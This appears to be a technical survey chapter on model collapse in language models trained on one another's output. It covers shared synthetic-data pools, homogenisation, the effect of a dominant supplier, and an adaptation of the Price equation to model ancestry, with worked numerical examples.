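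Disagreements like this are common in research on model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Three are based on the error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit, depending on the definition. Four are based on the model's output: variance falls to zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that never occur in real data. The last is a change in the *scaling law*, the relationship between the amount of data and the error.

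Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

A single result can combine several kinds of collapse. In the Gaussian theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the expected distance between the original curve and the latest one grows without limit, and the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts from its original value, not because the variance shrinks.

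Schaeffer and colleagues expect models that train on accumulating web data to avoid a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They expect some rare material to disappear, but they don't know how much or how quickly. This loss may matter more than average error for tracing ancestry, because rare phrases and mistakes are some of the best evidence of which model descends from which.

### Fresh human text

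The accumulating lines above never receive new human data, whereas people keep writing on the real web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a Gaussian line in which each new batch mixes real and synthetic numbers that the model cannot distinguish. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough.

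Convergence can be very slow, though. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error in the estimated mean shrinks about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above one half, the squared error falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to t^(−2(1 − α)), where α is the synthetic share of each batch and t is the number of batches. At 90 percent synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when most of the data are real. Estimates of the synthetic share of new web pages range from about a third to a half, which is close to the point where the slowdown begins.

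This result may be too optimistic for language models. A Gaussian model can match a Gaussian distribution perfectly, so the gap between real and synthetic numbers closes as the estimates improve. Chatbots have a persistent style, partly because developers train them to write differently from the average web page. If the gap between chatbot and human text never closes, language models are closer to the case that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, in which some error remains however much data the developer collects. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied.

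Developers may be able to limit the damage without knowing which texts people wrote. Gambetta and colleagues found that collapse was worst when models trained on the documents they could predict most easily (those with the lowest perplexity). Choosing the documents that were hardest to predict worked about as well as training on human text alone. They also note that repeated fine-tuning on the same human text can cause similar effects, so a loss of diversity doesn't by itself show that a model trained on other models' output.

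### What a single line leaves out

In a single line, all the model-written text comes from the line's own earlier members. If a habit persists, a researcher can't tell whether a model would pick it up equally well from an unrelated model. The researcher also can't observe developers preferring some parents to others. Under replacement, each generation has only one parent, so the selection term of the Price equation is always zero.

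The whole population can also keep its variety even if every line collapses. Suppose that 1,000 teams each ran the Gaussian example under replacement, each with its own first sample of 100 numbers. After 100 generations, the average variance within a line would be 37 percent of the original. But the lines' means would have drifted apart, and the differences between them would account for the other 63 percent. The total variance of the combined output would be about the same as at the start.

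This depends on the lines staying separate. Real models' output often ends up in the same web crawls, which could make the lines more alike or restore some of the variety each had lost.

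## Recursive training when many models share one pool of text

Training on a shared pool can restore variety to each model while making the models more alike. Suppose the 1,000 teams in the Gaussian example work separately for 100 generations, and then each team draws its next 100 numbers from the combined output of all the teams.

If the pool has variance V, each new curve has an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)V, as before, and the means of the curves have a variance of V/n. With n = 100, one generation of pooling completely changes how the variance is divided:

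| | Within curves | Between curves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 separate generations | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| After one more generation, drawn from the pool | 99% | 1% | 100% |

The typical curve is now about as broad as the whole population and nearly the same as every other curve. The total variance hardly changes, because the teams together draw 100,000 numbers and so lose only about 1/100,000 of it per generation.

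Pooling has therefore increased the variety in each model's output (*within-model diversity*) and almost eliminated the differences between models' outputs (*between-model diversity*). The loss of between-model diversity is called *homogenisation*. Someone who measured only one kind of diversity would report either a large gain or a large loss.

### What models gain from one another

The teams in this example train only on the pool. Real developers also have data of their own, which can keep their models different. Vu and colleagues studied K developers who each hold some private data and share some public data, all of it real. In every generation, their models contribute equally to a new pool of synthetic data, and each developer trains on its original data plus the pool.

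The theory uses linear regression. In the formula that each developer minimises, the pool has weight α, the private data (1 − α)β and the public data (1 − α)(1 − β). (The paper's verbal definition ties β to the public data instead, but the formula is what the proofs use.) All the models then change together according to

θ_t = P a + Q θ_{t−1} + noise

Here θ_t lists the parameters of all K models at generation t, and a lists the estimates from the original datasets alone. The matrix P determines how much those datasets influence each model, and Q determines how much the previous generation influences it through the pool.

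The equation is easiest to understand when there is only one parameter and all the datasets are equally informative. Model k's new estimate is then

θ_k = (1 − α)[β a_k + (1 − β) a_pub] + α m + noise

where a_k is the estimate from its private data, a_pub is the estimate from the public data, and m is the average of all the models in the previous generation. The other models affect model k only through their average, so this is a mean-field treatment.

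Every model trains on the same pool, so the last two terms cancel when we subtract one model from another. The difference between models k and j is (1 − α)β(a_k − a_j), compared with β(a_k − a_j) without the pool. The pool therefore multiplies the variance between models by (1 − α)². If α is 0.5, a quarter of that variance remains. The variance reaches this level in the first generation and stays there, because their private data make the models differ again in each generation.

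Random errors in the pool carry over to the next generation, multiplied by α. If α is below 1, old errors fade and the variance settles at a fixed level. If α is 1, they never fade, and the variance grows in proportion to the number of generations.

Vu and colleagues prove a similar result for regressions with many inputs. Each model's estimate converges in expectation to the true relationship, and its variance converges to a fixed level. The proof assumes that all the real data follow the same true relationship, that each developer's training mix contains enough information to determine every parameter, and that the weights and inputs stay the same across generations. It also requires the effect of applying Q repeatedly to shrink to zero. This last condition holds for every α below 1 if, for example, each model's synthetic inputs vary in the same way as its developer's private inputs.

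Assuming a single true relationship is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for traits like how often a model refuses requests. Developers may want different refusal rates, so their models have no true value to converge to.

In the linear theory, a model can also learn from data that its developer never had. Suppose only developer A has chemistry data. Developer B's model gets all its evidence about chemistry from the pool, so it can match A's model after one generation, even if α is very small. In simulations with four models, the models were more accurate with a small or moderate α than with no pool, and the gain was larger when private data had more weight.

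Vu and colleagues tested this with language models by fine-tuning three copies of OPT-350m, a larger relative of OPT-125m. One copy trained on physics, chemistry and biology questions, one on grade-school mathematics problems, and one on grade-school science questions. A collection of books served as the public data. In each of 15 generations, the models completed prompts from the three question sets, and each model then trained on a new mix of 12,500 examples. The team tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β.

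Without the pool, the models did much worse on one another's tasks than on their own. In one case, a model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the specialist's loss was about 2. When the models also trained on the pool, that model's loss fell to about 2. With α at 0.5, the models performed about equally well on each task, whatever the value of β. The two science models also helped each other when private data had some weight.

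This is good evidence that models can pick up skills from one another's text. It is weaker evidence of homogenisation, because two models can have the same loss on a test while giving different answers. The prompts in every generation came from the developers' original question sets, so some of what a model gained could have come from other developers' human-written questions rather than their models' answers.

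### One model or sixteen

If models can supply what others lack, a larger group might withstand recursive training better than one model. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. They started with identical copies of OPT-125m and divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles equally among them. Each model trained on its share, then wrote continuations of those articles. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained each model again on its new share. They did this for ten rounds, then repeated the experiment with GPT-2.

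The single-model case closely follows the OPT-125m experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, including its use of beam search. Hodel and West measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia articles and averaged it over the models in a group and over all the rounds so far. A single model did best over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and over the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best with both.

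Groups of one or two started well but deteriorated quickly, while the group of sixteen started badly and improved. Four models had the lowest perplexity averaged over ten rounds, but not necessarily in the tenth round, because the average includes the larger group's bad start. When Hodel and West continued the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models rose further. With OPT-350m, the best number over ten rounds was sixteen. Replacing 10 percent of the synthetic text with real articles in each round improved performance, mostly for the single model, but did not change the pattern.

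These groups differ in how much text each model trains on, as well as in the number of models. In each round, a single model trains on all 800,000 tokens, while each of sixteen models trains on only 50,000. Large groups start badly because each model trains on less real text. The smaller share could also explain why they deteriorate less later. If training on model-written text does damage, a model that trains on less of it should be damaged less, even if the other models contribute nothing useful.

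Hodel and West ran several further experiments to check this:

| Comparison | Data per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model training on its own output, with different amounts of data | Different | Similar perplexity |
| Two identical models and one model | Same | The second model did not prevent collapse |
| Two models with different articles and two with the same articles | Same | Different articles did better |
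| OPT-125m with GPT-2 and two copies of either | Same | The mixed pair did better |

The first check suggests that having less data doesn't by itself protect a model. The last two are more convincing, because each model had the same amount of data while the groups differed in how much their models had in common. They support the idea that models benefit from exchanging text when they have learned different things. However, the pair with different articles also had twice as much real text between them, and GPT-2 added information from a different pretraining corpus. The benefit may therefore come from the group having more human-derived information, which the models pass to one another.

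Another experiment fits this explanation. Hodel and West trained fresh copies of OPT-125m on text from either the single model or the group of sixteen. The copies performed about equally well, so the group's text was not simply better training data for any model. Hodel and West suggest that text helps a model most when it contains something the model hasn't already learned.

These checks don't establish the best number of models, because they compare only one model with two, or one pair with another. In the main experiment, the best number depends on a trade-off between how much data each model gets and how much the models differ. A developer who could add a model without taking data away from the others would face a different trade-off.

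### Convergence without retraining

Models can also become more alike while their weights stay the same. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, a shared collection of posts. The collection began with 20 posts about cryptocurrency, split about equally among positive, neutral and negative. At each step, every model read a random half of the collection and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. Each model did this 40 times, and one of its 40 sentences was added to the collection. After 60 steps, the models had written about 90 percent of the posts.

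To compare the answers, Wang and colleagues used an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each model's 40 answers and measured the distances between the three averages. A combined measure of these distances fell from about 20 to about 5. If all three pairs of averages were equally far apart, the distance within each pair fell from about 8 to about 2.

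The example answers show the same change. At first, Llama's answer predicted that the price would stay near $30,000, DeepSeek's cited companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. At step 60, all three answers listed mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base and regulatory decisions, in almost the same words. Each model's 40 answers also became nearly identical to one another.

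Part of this convergence could have happened without any model-written posts. Each model read about 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and random halves of a large collection tend to be more alike than random halves of a small one. Longer prompts may also lead to more general answers. A control experiment that added human posts at the same rate would separate these effects from the effect of models reading one another's answers.

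Wang and colleagues also sketch a proof for a simpler system, in which all the models mix the same fixed set of Gaussian curves and differ only in the weight of each curve. At every step, the models all move towards the average of everything they have collectively posted so far. The expected difference between two models falls by about 63 percent per step and so approaches zero. The proof relies on approximations and leaves out the original human posts, which would give the models some of the variety that private data provide in the theory of Vu and colleagues.

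These models converged because of the posts in their prompts, and without those posts they would answer as they did before. When a new model trains on text written by other models, their influence remains in its weights. The Bitcoin experiment is therefore closer to a chatbot that searches the web before answering than to one generation of models training on the output of another.

Similar convergence can happen when models see only each other's decisions. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) had language models judge product quality and hate speech one after another. Each model combined its reading of its own text with the earlier models' decisions. Eventually, those decisions outweighed anything a model could learn from its own text, so every later model made the same choice, even if it was wrong,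 and adding more models added no information.

### Three kinds of diversity

The studies by Vu, Hodel, Wang and their colleagues seem to disagree about whether a shared pool is good for diversity because they measured different things. Besides within-model and between-model diversity, a third measure is *coverage*, which is how much of the human data a model or group of models can still represent.

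| Study | Within each model | Between models | Coverage of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Not measured | Fell, judged by the losses on each task | Improved on other models' tasks |
| Hodel and West | Not measured separately | Set by the number of models | Best with four models over ten rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | Fell | Fell | Not measured |

Homogenisation can accompany better or worse coverage. Suppose ten models each encode a different set of 100 rare facts. If training on a shared pool gives every model all of these facts, each ends up with 1,000 and the population loses none. If training instead leaves every model with the same 100 facts, the population loses 900. The distance between the models falls to zero in both cases, so a measure like the one in the Bitcoin experiment couldn't distinguish the two outcomes.

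Hodel and West define the diversity of a group as the effective number of distinct, equally common models, which for their groups is the number of models. A group of sixteen models keeps a diversity of sixteen even if the models become identical after exchanging text. Their results therefore show the effect of starting with more models, not of keeping the models different.

Perplexity varied more across the original training articles in larger groups, but it was also higher on average, so some of the extra variation came from models representing the human articles less well. The variation shrank between the first and last rounds in every group, including the larger ones, which began with more of it.

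All three experiments have an important limitation as evidence about diffuse ancestry. Every model draws evenly on the whole pool, so the rows of the lineage map differ only by sampling error. Because no model's sources differ systematically from the average, the experiments assume a mean field and can't test whether one is adequate.

### When one model dominates the pool

Real models don't write equal amounts of text. Vu and colleagues briefly consider a market with one dominant company and suggest that it reduces to a single model training on its own output. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested cases between this extreme and equal shares. In each of five generations, they had eight small open models from six organisations write a pool of 2,100 short texts, then fine-tuned every model on the whole pool, starting from its original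 weights.

In the equal-share population, each model wrote 12.5 percent of the pool. In other populations, Phi-2 wrote 28, 50 or 90 percent, or one of two other models wrote half. None of Phi-2's larger shares brought the other models closer to Phi-2's text than equal shares did, and the 90 percent share left them farther from it.

Instead, all the models drifted together in a direction of their own. In the equal-share population, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Most of this drop came from Liu and Han's settings for producing text, which penalised words that a text had already used. Such penalties affect common words most. When Liu and Han removed them, the models used more of these words with each generation. So a population can move together because its members use the same method to produce text, even if none of them is steering the others.

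A dominant model's largest effect was on the speed of this drift. The table shows how far each population had fallen behind an equal-share population after five generations, in two runs. The *effective number of parents* is the number of equal contributors that would make the pool just as concentrated, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared output shares.

| Largest contributor | Effective number of parents | Generations behind |
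|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 28% | 6.6 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| Phi-2, 50% | 3.5 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| Phi-2, 90% | 1.2 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| SmolLM2, 50% | 3.5 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 50% | 3.5 | Slightly ahead in both |

Three of these populations have the same effective number of parents but drifted at different speeds, so concentration alone doesn't determine the speed. Liu and Han suggest that a dominant model slows the others' drift if it changes slowly itself, because it keeps filling the pool with text like that of earlier generations. Phi-2 drifted much less when it dominated the pool, but Qwen3 didn't. Filling half the pool with human text slowed the drift about as much as filling 90 percent of it with Phi-2's text.

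Whether these models became more alike depends on which embedding model is used to compare their texts. With one, the average distance between them fell from 101 to 21 over five generations, but with another it hardly changed. The Bitcoin experiment used a single embedding model, which is a reason for caution, although its example answers make the convergence hard to doubt.

The result might also differ if influence could build up over time. Liu and Han returned to the original weights in every generation, whereas Vu and colleagues continued from the previous generation's weights. Each model also made only one pass through texts of at most 128 tokens, so the training was light. Heavier or continued training might make the other models more like a dominant one. Developers who pretrain from scratch also start with new weights, but they train on far more text and their crawls accumulate.

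This experiment tests the effect of unequal output shares, which change what the shared average contains. Every model still trains on the same pool, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when models have different sources.

### When models have different sources

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents the population as a network to allow for different sources. The connection from model j to model i is weighted by the fraction of i's synthetic training data that j wrote, so the network maps each model's ancestry.

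They then ask how much the models still differ once repeated training has stopped changing them. In the simplest case, all models have the same synthetic share, influence is equal in both directions, and each model reproduces the average features of its training mix exactly. The variance between the models is then at most

D_data / (1 + λμ)²

Here D_data is the variance between the models' real datasets, and λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, α/(1 − α). The connectivity μ is small if the network contains groups with few links between them. If every model draws equally on all the others and itself, μ is 1 and the formula gives (1 − α)² × D_data, the same reduction as in the one-parameter example with a shared pool.

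The result can be very different if the population has two separate groups. Suppose half the models write and train mostly in English and the other half in Chinese. Each model takes 95 percent of its synthetic data from its own group, spread evenly, and 5 percent from the other. Then μ is 1 − (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.1. With α at 0.5, the variance between the two groups' averages is 1/1.1², or about 83 percent of what it would be without synthetic data. If all the models shared one pool, it would be 25 percent.

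The variance among models in the same group still shrinks to 25 percent of its original value. A single average over the whole population would therefore be accurate for differences within a language but badly wrong for those between the two languages. Separate averages for English and Chinese would capture most of what the single average misses, without a record of every parent.

Wei and colleagues tested their theory with four image generators and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. Three generators each had real pictures from only two or three categories, and the fourth had all ten. In most of the networks, the generators became more alike when they used more synthetic data, and faster when they had more links to one another. But when generators trained only on their own output, instability kept their pictures different. The results support the general pattern,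 but each setting had only one run, and text could behave differently from pictures.

The network can also determine whether training is stable. An error in one model can pass through others and return to the first. The theory guarantees that small errors will die out only if no such loop amplifies them. One tightly connected group could therefore be unstable even if errors fade in the rest of the population.

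The average share of human data across a population of models can also hide the fact that some of them receive none. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives an example with four models and one source of natural data. Three of the models receive nothing from that source, even indirectly, and collapse as training continues. The fourth trains on natural data and on text from one of the other three.

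## The Price equation when every earlier model is a parent

The basic Price equation assumes that each child has exactly one parent. A model trained on a recent web crawl has many parents, and it also learns from people, who aren't part of the model population. Biologists have extended the equation to cover sexual reproduction and migration, which pose similar difficulties.

### Dividing a child among its parents

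Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each of which gets credit for a fraction of it. For language models, the obvious fractions are the ancestry weights a_ij. A parent's fitness is then the total of its column in the lineage map, which is the number of children it gets credit for. Dividing each total by the average over all parents gives the relative fitness u_j, and the equation becomes

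Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) + E(δ)

Here δ_i is child i's trait minus the weighted average of its parents' traits, Σ_j a_ij z_j. Cov(u, z) is the selection term, as before, and E(δ), the average of δ_i over the children, is the transmission term.

For example, suppose models A, B and C include a bulleted list on 20, 50 and 80 percent of the pages they write, so their traits are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5. One child has ancestry weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the three parents, and another has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The parents' total weights are therefore 0.95, 0.45 and 0.60, and dividing these by their mean gives relative fitnesses of 1.425, 0.675 and 0.9. The selection term is −0.0525. It is negative because A, which uses lists least, has the largest total weight. The weighted averages of the parents' traits are 0.32 for the first child and 0.575 for the second. If the children's actual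 traits are 0.35 and 0.60, they exceed those averages by 0.03 and 0.025, so the transmission term is the mean of these differences, +0.0275. The two terms add up to −0.025, so the mean trait falls from 0.5 to 0.475.

The selection term depends only on the column totals, so two lineage maps with the same totals give the same selection term, even if they differ in how much each child got from each parent.

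### Children with missing parents

Price's original version has no place for a child whose parents are outside the population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, removed this restriction by allowing any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. A child can have one link, several or none. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, sets out their equation with three terms on the right-hand side. With the link counts divided by their averages, it is

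z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(c, z) + L(z′ − z) − Cov(d, z′)

The primes mark the children's traits. The number c is a parent's number of links relative to the average parent's, and d is a child's number of links relative to the average child's. L is an average over all the links.

Cov(c, z) is selection. L(z′ − z) is transmission, the average difference between the two ends of a link. Subtracting Cov(d, z′) makes each child count once, because an average over links counts a child with two parents twice and omits a child with none.

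Suppose one parent model uses a phrase in 12 percent of its answers and another uses it in 30 percent. They are followed by three child models. The first is a fine-tune of the first parent and uses the phrase in 12 percent of its answers. The second is an equal merge of both parents and uses it in 21 percent. The third, trained from scratch on old human text, uses it in 3 percent. The average falls by 9 points, from 21 percent among the parents to 12 percent among the children.

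Two of the three links come from the first parent. The parents average 18 over these links, which is 3 points below their plain average, so the selection term is −3. The children also average 18 over the links, because the merged child counts twice, so the transmission term is zero. The children's plain average is 12, and the remaining −6, two-thirds of the total fall, comes from the covariance between their link counts and their traits.

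If every child has exactly one parent, d is the same for all of them, so the last term is zero and the equation reduces to the basic Price equation. The same is true if every child has exactly two parents.

Counting links works less well for a merge of ten models, because the merge gets ten times the weight of a fine-tune in the average. Fractional links avoid this if every child's fractions add up to the same total. LaGatta extends the equation to fractional links and mentions a child with two parents, only one of whom is accounted for. A model trained partly on the shared pool and partly on human text is much like that child.

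Frank gives a simpler version, in which a fraction p of the descendants have no ancestors in the population:

Δz̄ = (1 − p)(selection + transmission) + p(z̄_out − z̄)

Here z̄_out is the average trait of the unconnected descendants. In biology these could be immigrants, and in culture they could be newly invented ideas. In the model population, they correspond to human writing.

### Membership by degrees

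Generations of models overlap. A model released in early 2026 may have trained on the shared pool and started adding text to it within weeks, so in any comparison covering that year it is partly a parent and partly a child. Borgstede handles this by giving each item two degrees of membership between 0 and 1, one among the sources and one among the outcomes, so the two groups can overlap.

Borgstede uses a separate weight, called recurrence, for the strength of the relation between each source and each outcome. A honeybee daughter gets half her genome from each parent, so her weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A son gets his whole genome from his mother, so his are 1 and 0. A source's fitness is its average recurrence over all the outcomes, scaled so that the mean fitness is 1. The change in the average trait is the covariance of fitness and trait among the sources, plus the average difference between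 each outcome's trait and the value predicted from its sources. If every model belongs wholly to one generation and the recurrence weights are the ancestry weights, this is the many-parent equation above.

Degrees of membership can also represent fading influence. When Borgstede applies the equation to learning by reinforcement, past events gradually count less as sources. The same approach could work for older chatbots, since their pages make up a shrinking part of each new crawl.

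The recurrence weights, like the ancestry weights, have to be known in advance, and Borgstede acknowledges that one person's influence on another is often hard to measure.

### Three models and human text

In one special case, nobody needs the individual ancestry weights. The following derivation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fitted model of the real population. It assumes that

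- every new model takes a share α of its training text from the pool and the rest from people,
- every new model's ancestry weights equal the output shares s_j, and
- every new model copies faithfully, so its trait equals the average in its training text.

If h is the trait value of human text, each child's trait is

z′ = α Σ s_j z_j + (1 − α)h

To get the change in the mean, subtract the parents' mean, written as αz̄ + (1 − α)z̄:

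Δz̄ = α(Σ s_j z_j − z̄) + (1 − α)(h − z̄)

With K earlier models, the average output share is 1/K, so K × s_j is model j's share relative to the average. These relative shares average 1, and the average of K s_j z_j is Σ s_j z_j, so the first bracket is a covariance:

Δz̄ = α Cov(K s, z) + (1 − α)(h − z̄)

This is Frank's simplified formula with p = 1 − α and no transmission term, because faithful copying sets transmission to zero.

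Suppose that models A, B and C again use lists on 20, 50 and 80 percent of their pages, and that they wrote 60, 30 and 10 percent of the pool. People use lists on 40 percent of their pages, and a quarter of the new models' training text comes from the pool.

| | Trait | Output share | Relative output share (K s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

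The models' plain mean is 0.5 and the pool mean is 0.35, so the covariance is −0.15. Multiplying by α gives a selection effect of −0.0375. Human text contributes 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.5), or −0.075. The total change is −0.1125, so the new models use lists on 38.75 percent of their pages. Human text has twice as much effect as selection, mainly because there is three times as much human text as model text.

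Human writing is partly inside the population if people pick up habits from chatbots. In that case, h also depends on earlier models, and some of what looks like outside influence is inheritance that passed through a person.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation gives the same total but divides it differently. If each page in the training text counts as a descendant, a quarter of the pages have a link to a model and the rest have none. Selection is then the full −0.15, transmission is zero, and the covariance with the number of links adds 0.0375. Human text seems to raise the use of lists in this version, whereas it lowered it in Frank's. Both are correct, because people use lists less than the average model does (40 against 50 percent) but more than the average model-written page does (35 percent).

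If the descendants are whole models instead of pages, every child has the same total weight of links, and the covariance with link number is zero. The 0.0375 then counts as transmission, because each child uses lists more often than the earlier models it is linked to. The sizes of the selection and transmission terms therefore depend on what we count as a descendant and how we treat outside sources.

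### Assuming equal shares

Assuming that unknown output shares are equal makes the selection term zero, whatever the traits are. If each model had written a third of the pool, every relative share would be 1, and the covariance of a constant with anything is zero.

The measured fall in the mean is still 0.1125, so the missing selection has to turn up under another heading:

| Assumption | Selection | Transmission | Human text | Total |
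|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output shares | −0.0375 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.1125 |
| Equal shares | 0 | −0.0375 | −0.075 | −0.1125 |
| Equal shares and no human text | 0 | −0.1125 | not counted | −0.1125 |

A researcher who assumes equal shares but allows for human text would expect the new models to use lists on 42.5 percent of their pages. The actual figure is 38.75 percent, so the new models would seem to copy their parents imperfectly. A researcher who assumes equal shares and counts only earlier models as parents would attribute the whole change to a failure of transmission. A developer might then search post-training for whatever is suppressing lists and find nothing, because every model in this example copies its training text perfectly.

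Assuming that all models contribute equal shares of text is harmless if they do, or if the trait being studied is uncorrelated with how much text a model contributes. In the theory by Vu and colleagues, developers contribute equal amounts of synthetic text, so selection among their models is zero by design. Among real models, though, a few companies' chatbots probably write most of the pool, and those chatbots may share habits that smaller developers' models lack.

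### Whether output share counts as fitness

Output share counts as fitness in the Price equation. An animal with high fitness has many offspring, while a chatbot that fills the web with text gets a larger part in each model developers train, without causing them to train more. The equation treats these cases alike, because a model gets credit for 1,000 children whether it is the only parent of 1,000 models or supplies a tenth of the inheritance of 10,000.

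A model's share of the pool is a doubtful measure of its fitness. In Frank's definition, a parent's fitness depends on the fraction of descendants that derive from it, so a model can write most of the pool and still have low fitness if developers discard its pages. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) also separates fitness from performance, since a constraint can stop the best-performing types from spreading.

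Corpus filters are a constraint of this kind. If a filter keeps a fraction k_j of model j's text, the share that matters is

s_j* = k_j s_j / Σ_m k_m s_m

If the filter drops half of model A's pages and keeps everything else, A's share of the model-written text falls from 60 to about 43 percent, and α falls from 25 to about 19 percent. Selection shrinks from −0.0375 to about −0.016, and the effect of human text grows to about −0.081. If the filter kept only a tenth of A's pages, selection would become positive, even though A wrote more of the original pool than B and C together. Developers use different filters, so a model can have high fitness among one company's models and low fitness among another's.

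A filter can also act on the trait directly. If it drops half of all pages that contain a list, the share of A's remaining pages with lists falls from 20 to about 11 percent. This change counts as selection if the parents are pages, but as transmission if the parents are models, because A's contribution no longer matches the rate at which A writes lists. Frank explains that biologists handle nested cases like this by applying the Price equation again inside the transmission term, as they do when selection acts both within groups and between them.

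The result also depends on which models are included in the population. Suppose a fourth model, D, uses lists on 90 percent of its pages but wrote none of the pool. Including D raises the parents' mean to 0.6 and changes the selection effect from −0.0375 to −0.0625, even though the new models learn the same things. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, and people may never use many of them to write a web page. If each model counted once, the selection term would mostly measure the difference between popular and unpopular models.

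Counting text instead of models avoids this. In Borgstede's terms, each model's membership among the sources would equal its output share, which makes output share a population weight instead of the fitness it is when each model counts once. The starting average is then the pool mean, 0.35. Every model has the same fitness, so selection is zero. The average rises by 0.0375 to 0.3875, entirely because of human text. Lists are therefore more common in the new models' writing than they were in the pool, even though they became rarer from one generation of models to the next.

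A trait can also have high fitness without anyone liking it. Model A might have written most of the pool because it was free to use. Luck also counts as selection in the Price equation, since a crawler that happens to save more of A's pages raises A's realised share. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* gives a version of the equation for populations open to immigration that covers both chance and systematic influences. Applying it to language models would require estimating the output shares that other crawls might have produced, as well as the actual shares.

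### The bookkeeping objection

Once we know the traits, the shares and α, we can calculate the new models' average directly. Splitting the change into selection and other effects adds no information, which is a long-standing complaint about the Price equation. Nowak and Highfield, as Frank quotes them, call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent.

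According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. The selection term can be the same for a mild bias among very different models and an extreme one among similar models. For the three models here, the covariance of −0.15 equals the variance of the trait, 0.06, times a slope of −2.5, which is how steeply relative output falls as the trait rises. If the traits had been 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 and model A had written the whole pool, the covariance would also have been −0.15, but with a variance of 0.015 and a slope of −10.

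Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology and says he was probably the first to call it one. He replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting expressions, and that some rewritings are useful because they reveal connections. Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, also defends the equation mainly as a general theory of selection, not as a way to predict evolutionary change. In the case of equal shares, for example, the equation can't supply the missing shares, but it shows which term will contain the error.

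The equation can also help to organise measurements. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, measured both sides of it separately in populations of self-copying computer programs. They could do this because they knew every program's parent, and they kept most populations to 400 programs so that they could track every lineage. They found strong selection on the amount of information in a program's code, weak selection on the code's length, and none on a marker they had designed to be neutral. With web text, researchers would usually have to calculate transmission as the remainder, so the two sides would agree automatically.

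In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the equation within the training of a language model. Their population is the set of answers a model could give, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints, varied how often the hints were right, and rewarded only correct answers. At each update they estimated the covariance between fitness and following a wrong hint. The running total of these covariances closely matched the change in hint-following measured on separate samples. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

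The reward had no term for hints, so this is good evidence that a habit can spread because it is correlated with success. But the covariance didn't predict the change, because calculating the covariance requires the updated model's probabilities. The team got its causal evidence by varying the accuracy of the hints while keeping the underlying problems the same.

To get predictions about the shared pool, researchers would have to add a causal model of output shares. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, takes a step towards this by using regression to describe fitness in terms of several traits. With the use of lists (z) and price (y) as the two traits, the selection term becomes

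Cov(u, z) = β_z Var(z) + β_y Cov(y, z)

where β_z is the effect of lists on relative output at a given price, and β_y is the effect of price at a given use of lists. If people choose A only because it is free, β_z is zero and the whole −0.15 comes from price. Making C the free model could then reverse the output shares and turn the selection effect into +0.0375. If people choose A because they dislike lists, changing the price would matter less. The Price equation gives the same −0.15 in both cases. Regression coefficients can mislead too, if a cause is missing from the model.

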